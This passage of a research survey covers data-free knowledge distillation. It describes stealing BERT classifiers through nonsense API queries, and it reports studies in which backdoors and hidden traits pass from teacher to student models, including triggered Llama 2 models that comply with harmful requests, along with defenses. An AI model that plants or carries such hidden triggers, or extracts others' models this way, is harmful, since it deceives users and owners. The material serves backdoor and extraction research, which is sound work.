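Unlike food pictures or static, these images came from a search that used the teacher's gradient to target whatever the student had not yet learned. The experiments are good evidence that a person can't tell what a student will learn by looking at its transfer set. But like inversion, they are a weak test of transfer through unrelated data.

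### Generator collapse

A GAN's generator sometimes produces nearly the same image for every random vector, which is called mode collapse. Rewarding a generator for disagreement between student and teacher encourages this, because the generator can score highly by repeating a single image on which the two networks differ strongly.

Fang and colleagues argue that the adversarial game corrects a lack of variety by itself. If the generator's images are all alike, the student quickly learns to match the teacher on them, the disagreement disappears, and the generator has to produce something else. Almost every image in their samples was different. Micaelli and Storkey tried adding a loss term that rewards diversity, but it made the student worse. They think the game provides enough variety without it.

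Shao, Zhang and Wang argue in *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025, first released in 2023) that generators trained only on the networks' outputs collapse easily, and that matching the teacher's batch-normalization statistics reduces the problem. Zhao, Sun and colleagues, in *Dual Discriminator Adversarial Distillation for Data-free Model Compression* (2021), trained a generator to minimize the gap between those stored statistics and the statistics of its own images while maximizing the absolute error between student and teacher.

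In the comparison compiled by Tran and colleagues, DFQ, which adds these statistics to the adversarial game, reached 77.01% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet pair, about 9 points more than Micaelli and Storkey's method. With a WideResNet-40-2 teacher and a WideResNet-40-1 student, the gain was under 1 point (54.43% against 53.60%). Using the statistics also requires a teacher that stores them.

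Text generators can collapse as well. *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020) trained an adversarial generator for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Without pre-training and an extra loss term, the generator produced only repeated common words, and the student reached 56.3% accuracy. With both, the generator produced varied nonsense, and the student reached 65.1%.

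The clearest measurement of collapse comes from Tran and colleagues' NAYER, which replaces the generator's random input with an encoding of the category name. The encoding of "dog" never changes, so the generator produced almost the same dog each time. On CIFAR-10, the student reached only 13.52% accuracy with this input, against 90.14% with random vectors. Joining the encoding and a random vector into one input gave 13.29%, because the generator learned to ignore the random part. Tran and colleagues then inserted a small layer between the encoding and the generator and gave it new random weights in every round, which raised accuracy to 93.48%. When they did not reset the weights between rounds, accuracy fell to 14.82%.

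The category names contributed little. The CIFAR-10 student scored 93.90% when the phrases contained only the category's number and 94.07% when they contained real names. The generator needed a different, stable input for each category and a new source of randomness in each round.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, describe a partial form of collapse that remains in current generators. In the middle of training on CIFAR-10, images of birds and frogs are fairly clear, while those of weaker categories are abstract noise. They trace this to the teacher, which is more accurate on some categories than others and so guides the generator unevenly, and find that further training strengthens the bias. (Birds and frogs are also the categories to which Micaelli and Storkey's networks assigned most noise, which may be a coincidence.)

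The method keeps the generator from relying on a few image frequencies by randomly strengthening or weakening each one inside the generator and mixing in frequency strengths from other categories. Low frequencies carry an image's broad shapes and high ones its fine detail. The images become more diverse, but training becomes less stable, because diversity requires outputs spread over many categories while distillation requires sharp ones. To steady training, the method removes the strongest frequencies and adds a second task of restoring them.

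### Forgetting earlier images

The generator changes during training, so the student's transfer set changes too, and learning from new images can undo what the student learned from old ones. In the first section, training on the input (1, 1) brought a linear student of the teacher 2x₁ − x₂ to weights (0.5, 0.5), which give the correct output there, 1. Training next on (1, 0) alone takes the weights to (2, 0.5), which are correct on (1, 0) but give 2.5 on (1, 1). The student loses a correct answer even though its distance from the teacher's weights falls from 2.12 to 1.5. Training on both inputs together recovers the teacher exactly.

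The usual remedy, used by NAYER and several other methods, is to store the generated images and train the student on random draws from the store, so it keeps seeing old ones. Tran and colleagues varied the size of the store on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-16-1 student. Accuracy rose steadily from 90.41% with 5,000 stored images to 91.94% with all of them. But an older method built around such a store peaked at 74.12% with 10,000 images and fell to 70.72% when it kept them all, so old images can also lower accuracy, perhaps because early ones are poor.

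### How far the approach has come

Most strong methods now combine disagreement with other objectives. NAYER's generator minimizes a sum of three terms, which push it to make images that the teacher assigns to the intended category, that match the teacher's stored batch-normalization statistics, and on which the student disagrees with the teacher. With a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, this gave 95.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.54% on CIFAR-100, within half a point of the teacher on both. A run with a WideResNet pair took about 7 hours on one GPU, compared with 31 for DeepInversion. On full ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as both teacher and student, the student reached 68.92%, compared with 75.45% for the teacher.

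By 2026 the main difficulty had shifted from small photographs to larger ones with vision transformers as teachers. In that setting, even the generator by He and colleagues left students at least 12 points behind those trained on real photographs.

*Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) questions whether compressing a model ever requires working without data. Engineers have to check a compressed model on real examples before using it, and they could put a few of those in the transfer set. In the paper's experiments, distilling with a small share of the real data beat data-free methods by a wide margin. The objection is reasonable for compression but weaker when someone copies another party's model.

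## Text classifiers copied from nonsense word sequences

Someone copying another party's model usually lacks its training data and weights, and can only send it inputs and record the outputs. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied text classifiers this way in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. Their teachers were versions of BERT, a language model that learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning BERT into a classifier means adding a small output layer and training the whole network a little further on labeled examples. The students also started as BERT, but their fine-tuning used only the teacher's answers to random words or to unrelated Wikipedia text.

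Methods that adjust an image using the teacher's gradient are hard to apply to text because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. Krishna and colleagues had limited success searching for queries near the teacher's decision boundaries and relied on random sampling instead.

### Building the queries

The copied teachers performed four tasks. For sentiment, the model labels a sentence positive or negative. For inference, it decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For question answering, it picks out the words in a paragraph that answer a question. The fourth task is answering yes-or-no questions about a paragraph.

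The random queries had the following form:

- Sentiment: a string of words drawn uniformly from the 10,000 most common words in a Wikipedia corpus, as long as a typical Wikipedia sentence.
- Inference: a premise made in the same way, and a hypothesis that copies it with three words swapped for random ones.
- Question answering: a paragraph of words drawn according to how often they occur in Wikipedia, and a question of 5 to 15 words drawn from that paragraph, with a word like "what" in front and a question mark at the end.

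For the yes-or-no task, the questions started with words like "is" or "did" and had no question mark. The Wikipedia versions used real sentences and paragraphs but still scrambled the questions and hypotheses.

One of the random questions was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" The teacher's answer was "Alumni terrestrial the of of roads Kashyap", a run of words from the equally meaningless paragraph.

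The relation between the two parts of a query mattered more than whether either part made sense. In natural language inference, a student trained on pairs of unrelated real Wikipedia sentences reached 52.03% accuracy. Students trained on random words reached 54.64% when the two parts were independent, 66.56% when the hypothesis was a shuffled premise, and 78.13% when it was the premise with three words replaced. These random words came from the real task's vocabulary, which someone without the data would not have. Common Wikipedia words gave 76.26%. The teacher nearly always labels unrelated pairs "neutral" or "contradiction" and mostly labels shuffled pairs "entailment", so neither kind of pair covers all three categories well. Noise images also failed to cover all categories well.

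A teacher that can decline to answer makes the imbalance worse. Krishna and colleagues trained one on a version of the question-answering task in which a third of the questions have no answer, and it labeled 97.2% of the random queries unanswerable. On answerable questions, the resulting student had an F1 score of 26.6, compared with 82.1 for the teacher. F1 measures the word overlap between two answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

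### Accuracy and agreement

The table shows results on real test questions. Each student trained on as many queries as the teacher had training examples. The question-answering figures are F1 scores and the others are percentages.

| Task | Queries | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy, random words | Student accuracy, Wikipedia | Agreement with teacher, random words | Agreement with teacher, Wikipedia |
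|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,349 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| Inference | 392,702 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 82.2 |
| Question answering | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 86.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | 76.1 | failed | 66.8 | – | 72.5 |

On yes-or-no questions, training on random words did not converge. The student trained on Wikipedia text scored less than 5 points above the 62.1% achieved by always giving the more common answer. Krishna and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no answers carry too little information for such a complex task, or that the teacher was too weak. With fifty times as many Wikipedia queries, the student scored 72.7%.

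More queries also helped with question answering. With ten times as many, the student scored 85.8 when trained on random words and 89.4 when trained on Wikipedia text, which was about a point below the teacher. Sentiment classification needed far fewer Wikipedia queries, since a tenth of them gave 89.6%, but a tenth of the random-word queries gave 75.9%.

The Wikipedia student agreed with its teacher less than independently trained teachers agreed with one another. In another experiment, five question-answering teachers trained on the real data, differing only in random seed, agreed with one another at 90.4 F1 on real test questions, compared with 86.6 for the Wikipedia student and its teacher.

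On nonsense questions, the students copied something specific to their teacher. On new queries of the kind they had trained on, students agreed with their teachers at 59.2 for Wikipedia queries and 50.5 for random ones. Independent teachers agreed with each other at 53.0 and 41.2. These gains of 6 and 9 points are small after training on more than 87,000 such queries.

Students trained on queries where the five teachers agreed performed much better than students trained on the same number of random queries. This suggests that students gain accuracy mainly from answers that competent models of the task share, and little from answers peculiar to one teacher. A trait that only one teacher has would show up in those peculiar answers.

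People usually didn't give the same answers as the teachers, even on queries where the teachers were unanimous. Three annotators matched the teachers' answers exactly on 23% of Wikipedia queries and 22% of random ones, compared with 77% of real questions. They mostly looked for words that the question and the paragraph shared, which suggests that shared words explain part of the teachers' behavior but not most of it.

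### Hard labels

Krishna and colleagues also trained students on only the teacher's top answer for each Wikipedia query. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on sentiment, from 77.8% to 77.1% on inference and from 66.8% to 66.0% on yes-or-no questions. The same change reduced ImageNet accuracy far more for students trained on crops of a single photograph. The number of categories probably explains much of the difference. With two categories, the teacher's probabilities contain one independent number, compared with 999 for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Krishna and colleagues did not test top-answer training with random words on these three tasks.

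### The student's pretraining

The students in the table started from the same public BERT weights as their teachers. To test how much this mattered, the researchers varied both the teacher and student models, using BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and BERT-base, which has 12. Each has its own pretrained weights. The students in this experiment trained on Wikipedia queries.

| Teacher | Student | Inference (%) | Question answering (F1) |
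|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7 | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5 | 81.2 |

The large student did better than the small one with either teacher. The small student scored higher with the small teacher than with the large one, by 3.2 points on inference and 1.8 on question answering, even though larger teachers are usually more accurate. This may be because the small student and small teacher shared a starting point, or because they were the same size, since a 12-layer student may not be able to reproduce what a 24-layer teacher computes.

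The student and teacher do not need to be the same pretrained language model. XLNet learned question answering from a BERT-large teacher better than BERT-large did, scoring 89.2 with Wikipedia queries and 80.9 with random words. XLNet also does better than BERT-large when both train on the real data.

Removing the pretraining hurt performance much more. The students were QANet models, question-answering networks with 1.3 million weights, and they started from random weights. QANet reached 79.5 when trained on real questions labeled by a BERT-large teacher, so it had enough capacity for the task. It reached only 58.9 when trained on Wikipedia queries and 55.9 when trained on random words. Those students still had word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from the contexts around each word. Without them, the scores were 70.3 with real questions, 54.0 with Wikipedia queries and 43.2 with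 random words. BERT-large had lost only 4.5 points when Wikipedia queries replaced the real data, while QANet with word vectors lost about 20. QANet also differs from BERT in size and design, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

Pretraining can make up for poor queries for the reason given earlier for linear models. In those models, any weight that the transfer inputs don't exercise keeps its starting value, which hurts a student that starts with random weights but not one that already agrees with the teacher on those weights.

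Nonsense queries can be enough if they exercise the parts of the network that fine-tuning changed. A string of random words has no grammar to learn from, but a pretrained student has already learned grammar and word meanings, so it only has to learn how the teacher uses them to produce answers. This is probably why random words worked much better for text than static did for images, where most students started from random weights.

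### Invented word vectors

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification*, found a way to apply inversion to text. BERT turns each word into a vector of numbers before processing it, and these vectors, unlike words, can change by small amounts. The method therefore skips the words and optimizes the vectors directly:

1. Draw random vectors to stand in for a sentence. Put the vectors of BERT's usual start and end markers around them, and mask a stretch of random length at the end.
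2. Adjust the vectors by gradient descent until the teacher assigns them to a chosen category.
3. Between these adjustments, take steps that make it harder for the student to predict a hidden vector from the others. This plays the part of the disagreement term in the image methods.
4. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities and its final internal representation at the start marker.

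The teacher was a 12-layer BERT-base. The tests covered news topics (AG News, four categories), encyclopedia topics (DBPedia, 14 categories) and film reviews (IMDb, positive or negative). The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Student | Inputs | AG News | DBPedia | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | Random words | 85.4 | 93.9 | 77.1 |
| 6 layers | Optimized vectors | 90.4 | 98.2 | 79.8 |
| 6 layers | Real data | 94.1 | 99.3 | 87.0 |
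| 4 layers | Random words | 78.5 | 77.3 | 67.6 |
| 4 layers | Optimized vectors | 88.2 | 94.1 | 77.2 |
| 4 layers | Real data | 93.8 | 99.3 | 85.9 |
| Teacher | – | 94.2 | 99.4 | 88.5 |

Optimized vectors beat random words in every test, and by more for the smaller student. Unoptimized random vectors gave 25.1% on AG News, which is chance. Optimizing them raised this to 44.2%, and adding the start and end markers raised it to 80.3%. The classifier takes its answer from the start marker's position, so without the marker its outputs probably had little to do with its normal behavior. Random words already have valid vectors, which may be why they did so much better than random vectors.

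All these students had a large head start because they began with several of the fine-tuned teacher's own layers and kept its word vectors. The choice of layers mattered a great deal. When Ma and colleagues copied layers 1, 5, 8 and 12 instead of 1, 4, 7 and 10, a text version of the data-impressions method lost 23.1% of its performance on AG News and 47.1% on DBPedia. Their own method lost 0.5 and 3.6 points.

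### A much smaller student

*Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* tests whether unrelated text is enough when the student is about 30 times smaller than its teacher (11 million weights against 340 million). The student trains on Wikipedia text, arranged much as in Krishna and colleagues' work, and on the output of the adversarial generator described in the previous section. Choosing a word blocks the gradient, so the generator uses a smooth approximation to the choice. The table shows accuracy or F1, in percent, on six tasks.

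| Task | Teacher | Student, real labels | Student, Wikipedia | Student, Wikipedia and generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.0 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 86.6 | 75.5 | 62.5 | 65.1 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 70.7 | 64.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 89.9 | 83.7 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 87.1 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| Does the paragraph answer the question? (QNLI) | 91.5 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 79.9 |

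The generator added between 0.8 and 2.6 points. On MNLI, the gain came from the "neutral" and "entailment" categories. In the Wikipedia pairs, word overlap had predicted the teacher's answer well. The generated premises and hypotheses rarely shared words, so the student could rely less on overlap.

Fluent text generated by GPT-2, an early language model, worked no better than the Wikipedia sentences. The GPT-2 text gave 83.1% on sentiment versus 83.2% for Wikipedia, and 60.0% versus 60.2% on MNLI.

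A small student falls further below its teacher than a full-size one on these queries. On MNLI, Krishna and colleagues' full-size student was 8 points below its teacher with Wikipedia queries, while the small student here was 24 points below without the generator. About 11 of those 24 points come from the student's size, since it is that far below its teacher even with real labels.

### Large language models

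Large language models write text instead of choosing a category, so the transfer set includes the text they write as well as the prompt. There seems to be no published test of distilling such a model on strings of purely random tokens (words and word pieces). The closest experiments, from September 2026, remove the content from the prompts. They use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer, the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer, and the student trains to match them.

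In *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the teacher writes the questions without seeing any examples. Students trained on 64 of these questions averaged 56.61% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.41% for students trained on about 17,000 real questions. With a different, much larger teacher, the averages were 49.16% and 47.36%. These are each run's best scores over several checkpoints, so small differences mean little.

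Li and colleagues then left the prompt empty. The first student kept 95.6% of the gain from the full dataset, the second 26.7%, and the third 7.4%. Before training, the first student made up a question and answered it in 62.0% of its outputs, the second in 11.8%, and the third in 0.1%. The third typically asked for a question instead. They conclude that empty prompts work only when the student supplies its own questions. The first two students' teachers were further-trained versions of the students themselves, while the third's was a separate, larger model. A shared origin may have helped, but the second student had one too and still gained little.

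Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, trained a student model on a single mathematics question. After 300 updates it had made 87% of the gain from training on the full dataset, and a question it never solved worked as well as an easy one. Templates that state no problem, and ordinary chat prompts unrelated to mathematics, worked nearly as well as the full dataset. To explain this, they grouped the positions in the students' answers into 200 clusters by the teacher's internal representation of each. Answers to one question reached 71.5% of the clusters that full-data training reached, and answers to 16 varied questions reached 98.9%.

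In these experiments the prompt can be empty or irrelevant because the student's own reasoning, which is far from nonsense, serves as the transfer set. The student must be able to produce that reasoning, so its pretraining also matters. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a fixed set of teacher text is less reliable for language models that write by filling in masked words over several rounds. Adding more teacher text did not steadily improve the student, partly because the half-finished texts a student produces as it writes differ from those made by masking the teacher's text.

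### Meaningless labels and unrelated text

In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), the teacher, a GPT-2 classifier, memorized 6,000 strings of three random numbers, each with a random label out of 1,000. A GPT-2 student trained on the teacher's soft targets for 80% of the strings, then correctly labeled more than 60% of the rest, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Because the strings don't predict their labels, there was no general skill to copy, and the student must have recovered the labels it hadn't seen from the teacher's probabilities on the strings it trained on.

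Krishna and colleagues' queries were nonsense, but the teacher still performed its task on them by labeling each string positive or negative. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained the student on text in which the teacher did not perform its task. They first fine-tuned the teacher, a large language model, to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which takes four whole numbers and returns four. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this. It then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to everyday instructions, and the researchers removed any text that contained digits or words from the task's prompt. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and trained on the remaining text.

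They scored predictions with R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that a model accounts for. The teacher reached 0.92. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, excluding any that the filter would remove, reached 0.38. The best linear formula fitted to the real examples reached 0.27, so the student had learned some of the nonlinear part of the function. Two other random networks gave weaker results.

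A student trained only on the tokens that the teacher wrote reached 0.00. It did learn to answer with four whole numbers every time, which the base model did in 0.1% of cases. Krishna and colleagues found a much smaller loss from hard labels, perhaps partly because their queries asked for an answer to the task, such as "positive", rather than the next word in a list.

Hard labels were enough to improve a skill the student already partly had. The same team fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions, using only the sampled tokens. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control trained on the base model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. When the researchers limited fine-tuning to the attention layers in both models, the student reached 59.8% and its teacher 95.2%.

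## Backdoors and other unrequested properties passed on without the original data

If a student can learn to count letters from text unrelated to counting, it might also pick up behavior its owner doesn't want. One way to test this is with a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor might label photographs correctly unless they have a small grid of pixels in one corner, in which case it always answers "truck". Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because their photographs lack the grid.

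Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested whether a backdoor survives distillation without the original data. To plant one, an attacker trains the teacher T to minimize the average over the training images of

L(T(x), y) + L(T(x + δ), t)

Here x is an image, y is its true category, δ is the trigger, t is the category the attacker chose, and L is the usual classification loss. The first term trains the ordinary task and the second trains the backdoor.

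### Ten backdoored teachers

The researchers planted a backdoor in each of ten CIFAR-10 teacher classifiers by altering 10% of the training images. Some triggers were small patterns, one was a watermark, and others changed the image too faintly for a person to notice. The teachers, all WideResNet-16-2s, classified 90.5% to 93.9% of clean photographs correctly. Their attack success rates, the share of triggered test images that they put in the attacker's chosen category, ranged from 94.3% to 100%.

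The students were WideResNet-16-1s, which are half as wide. They trained on one of four transfer sets:

- 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs;
- images from Micaelli and Storkey's generator, which searches for disagreement between student and teacher;
- images from CMI, a method that optimizes synthetic images using both disagreement and other measures of image quality;
- 10,000 crops of a single large picture, made with Asano and Saeed's procedure.

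The table shows attack success in percent for the teachers and for students trained on the first two sets. The last column shows results with the defense described below.

| Trigger | Teacher | Student, clean photographs | Student, generated images | Student, generated images and defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner grid | 99.9 | 4.3 | 96.9 | 0.7 |
| 3-by-3 patch | 98.7 | 1.7 | 96.8 | 33.3 |
| Watermark | 100 | 11.1 | 93.9 | 22.5 |
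| Blended pattern | 99.7 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 23.1 |
| 8-by-8 patch | 99.6 | 17.8 | 57.2 | 9.3 |
| Corner square | 97.8 | 9.1 | 37.8 | 1.9 |
| Pattern on correctly labeled images | 94.3 | 2.1 | 17.5 | 10.2 |
| Faint change to a few pixels | 99.6 | 3.7 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Faint change to the whole image | 100 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Faint wave | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A student with no backdoor still puts some triggered images in the attacker's category by mistake. If it misclassifies 25% of images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong categories, this rate is about 3%. Students trained on clean photographs averaged 5.5%, so they inherited little or no backdoor from most teachers, though the 17.8% rate for the 8-by-8 patch suggests some transfer. Students trained on generated images averaged 48%, and three of the ten exceeded 90%. Depending on the data-free method, three to eight triggers exceeded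 90%.

The students trained on clean photographs were also less accurate than those trained on generated images in seven of the ten cases, probably because 10,000 photographs is a small transfer set. They may therefore have copied less of everything, including the backdoor. A test on traffic signs makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. With the corner grid as the trigger, the student trained on clean signs was more accurate than the one trained on generated images (89.8% against 87.0%), yet its attack success rate was 0.3%, compared with 99.5% for the other student.

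The crops are the most direct comparison because there were as many of them as clean photographs. With the watermark, the attack success rate was 100% for the student trained on crops and 11.1% for the one trained on photographs.

Backdoors did not always pass to the student, even with generated images. The corner grid's attack success rate fell from 96.9% to 4.6% when a deeper teacher, a WideResNet-40-2, replaced the original. Hong and colleagues suggest that triggers spread over the whole image transfer badly. That fits the faint wave but not the watermark, which they also call a distributed trigger.

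### How a backdoor passes without triggered photographs

Hong and colleagues identify two routes. The first is through the inputs. Suppose a teacher and a student both give a clean picture the probabilities 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for truck, so the KL divergence between them is zero. Adding the trigger changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.01 and 0.99 but not the student's, because the student has no backdoor yet. The divergence rises to 2.22. A generator that searches for images on which the models disagree can therefore increase the divergence by adding something like the trigger, and the student then learns the teacher's response to it. The search can find the trigger this way, but it isn't guaranteed to. The researchers saw no obvious triggers in the generated images.

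The second route is through the teacher's outputs. Nobody used the teacher to make the crops, so no search could have put a trigger in them. The student still acquired the backdoor, so the teacher's probabilities for those crops must have contained information about it.

The linear example suggests that clean photographs do not contain the same information because training changes only the parts of a student that the transfer inputs exercise. Hong and colleagues propose that clean photographs barely activate the backdoor's units, whereas odd inputs, about which the teacher is unsure, activate some of them.

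To test this, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's logits on triggered photographs from its logits on clean ones, then applied it to the logits for the crops. It labeled crops as triggered three to four times as often for the watermark, whose backdoor transferred, as for the faint change to a few pixels, whose backdoor did not. This supports the explanation for crops, though it compares only two triggers. The same test on generated images showed no clear pattern, and they did not explain that case. The watermark also looks somewhat like random noise, so some heavily distorted crops may resemble it by chance.

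### A two-part defense

Their defense, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD, has one part for each route. The first part, called the shuffling vaccine, detects suspicious inputs. A backdoor usually depends on a few channels (groups of units that detect the same pattern) in the teacher's late layers, while an ordinary category depends on many. The method makes copies of the teacher with the late channels in random order. Shuffling changes the teacher's answer for most clean images but often not for triggered ones, so the method treats an image as suspicious if its answer stays the same. In one test, it ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one 98.4% of the time. Training then penalizes the generator for producing suspicious images and gives suspicious crops less weight in the student's loss.

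The second part, self-retrospection, runs near the end of training and needs only the student. It solves

min_θ max_δ average of KL( S(x; θ) ‖ S(x + δ; θ) )

where θ stands for the student's weights and δ for a small change applied to every image. The inner step finds the single change that most disturbs the student's outputs, which is a plausible guess at the trigger. The outer step trains the student to ignore it.

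With the corner grid, the vaccine alone reduced attack success from 87.8% to 0.3%, while self-retrospection alone reduced it only to 76.2%. With the watermark, attack success was 57.0% with the vaccine alone, 44.1% with self-retrospection alone, and 22.5% with both. Over all ten triggers, attack success on the defended students averaged about 10%, but they were 3 to 11 points less accurate on clean images than the undefended ones. For the watermark with crops, accuracy fell by 20 points. A person with no clean data can't easily tell which of the teacher's features belong to the task and which to the backdoor, so removing the backdoor also damages the features needed for the task.

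The defense also assumes that the backdoor came from ordinary poisoned training. A different team, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, studied teachers trained to push their outputs and inner activations on a second kind of image far from those on the first. If the second kind is photographs with the trigger, the result is a backdoor. Searching for images on which teacher and student disagree leads a generator to this second kind. Matching the teacher's stored batch-normalization statistics pushes it the same way, because those statistics average over both kinds.

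With one data-free method, students of backdoored teachers had attack success rates of 71.3%, 100%, 99.9% and 99.9% for four triggers. Several students made with two other methods also had a 100% attack success rate, but their accuracy was 10%. A student that assigns every image to the attacker's category would get the same two scores, so these results don't show whether the backdoor was passed on.

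The team reports that the 2023 defense works poorly here and proposes another. Small adversarial changes rarely alter the teacher's answer to a triggered image, because the trained-in response lies far from the teacher's decision boundaries. Their method therefore distills only on synthetic images whose answers change easily and trains the student to differ from the teacher on the rest. It lowered the four rates to 2.9%, 11.4%, 43.1% and 65.5%, with large differences between runs. The same kind of training can also stop someone from copying a model without its owner's permission.

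A student can acquire a backdoor even if its teacher has none. In Ma (2025), *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, the attacker tampers with the transfer set rather than the teacher, adding images that contain a trigger and that the clean teacher already assigns to the attacker's chosen category. The student then learns to associate the trigger with that category.

### Invariances, weaknesses and biases

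Most of a network's unrequested properties arise from its ordinary training, unlike backdoors, which are planted on purpose. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues tested whether several such properties pass from teacher to student by comparing each distilled student with one trained without a teacher.

One property was insensitivity to color. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered colors, and it gave the same answer to an original photograph and a recolored copy 92.5% of the time. An independent ResNet-18, trained without altered colors, did so 71.3% of the time. A ResNet-18 distilled from the teacher did so 82.1% of the time, although it had never trained on recolored photographs either. Distillation from a teacher without the color training gave a much smaller gain, so most of the gain came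 from this teacher.

Distillation also passed on the teacher's weaknesses. Adversarial images built to fool a ResNet-50 teacher fooled an independent student 44.2% of the time and a distilled student 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the method. In a separate control, adversarial images built for an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally, so distillation had made the student more vulnerable to its teacher's weaknesses but not more fragile in general. This added vulnerability appeared even when distillation did not improve the student's accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide to what else has passed to the student.

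They also compared maps of the image regions on which each network's answer depended. For well over half of 5,000 test photographs, the distilled student's map resembled the teacher's more closely than the independent student's did. In another test, the teacher classified faces by gender and was less accurate for one racial group because its training set was unbalanced. A student trained alone on a different set was about equally accurate for all groups. When the student was instead distilled from the teacher on that same set, its overall accuracy was higher, but the gain was smallest for the group on which the teacher was weak.

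Little of this transferred when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student was a convolutional network. Adversarial images fooled distilled and independent students about equally often.

These experiments show that a student can acquire a property that its training images never display. For example, a student that never trains on recolored photographs still learns something about how its teacher would classify them. But the experiments mostly used ordinary images of the task, usually with true labels as well, so they don't show that such properties pass through unrelated inputs.

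### How close this comes to trait transfer

The crop experiment is the closest of these to subliminal learning, because nobody asked for the backdoor, normal use would not reveal it, and the images came from a picture chosen without regard to the trigger.

However, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same ten categories in which the backdoor appears. If a crop makes the teacher assign slightly more probability to the attacker's category, the student learns that increase directly. When a language model's trait passes through lists of numbers, the student gets no such direct signal from the sampled text. The generator's images are even weaker evidence, because they may contain the trigger.

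The results with crops also show that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student without shared initialization. The student was half as wide as its teacher, so it could not have started from the same weights.

### Backdoors in language models

Language models allow a stricter test, since the student can train on text that contains neither the trigger nor the hidden response. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six versions of Llama 2 with existing backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They distilled each into a clean Llama 2 by training it on the teacher's probabilities for a public set of ordinary instructions. The teachers complied with 10.3% to 93.3% of harmful requests containing the trigger, and the students with 0.7% to 5.7%.

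This matches the result for images, where clean photographs passed on little. De Muri and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to the rarity of the triggers, which occur in at most about 1% of the instructions. They warn against relying on it, because backdoors designed with distillation in mind reached students at rates of up to about 60%.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of the kind of text and the kind of training signal separately. The teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger (98.5% to 100%). The students trained on 3,000 examples, either number sequences or answers to general questions, and learned from either the sampled text or the teacher's probabilities. The table gives the percentage of triggered requests that the students refused, averaged over four triggers and four students.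 Models that had not been distilled refused 2.19%.

| Training signal | Number sequences | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 2.12 | 1.31 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 9.91 | 31.03 |

Sampled text passed on nothing measurable, while the teacher's probabilities passed on a good deal, up to 85.5%. The students that learned to refuse did so in their own words, and none ever repeated the teacher's fixed refusal sentence word for word.

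When the teachers had trained on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, students that trained only on number sequences sampled from them gained 3.17 points on average. This is weak evidence that knowledge of the test was passed on. Each question is worth about half a point, so the gain amounts to about six questions. Only one student had a control, and it gained 3.54 points with the test-trained teacher and 2.02 with a teacher that had not trained on the test. The same student gives better evidence on ARC-Challenge, a set of easier science questions, where it gained 6.31 points with the test-trained teacher and lost 2.56 with the control. Most results come from a single training run.

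Mansurov and colleagues suggest that broad knowledge shifts a teacher's outputs almost everywhere, whereas a backdoor leaves them nearly unchanged until the trigger appears. The amount of data may matter as much as this difference. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student from the same base model on number sequences that contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names. It also did so on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had never trained on.

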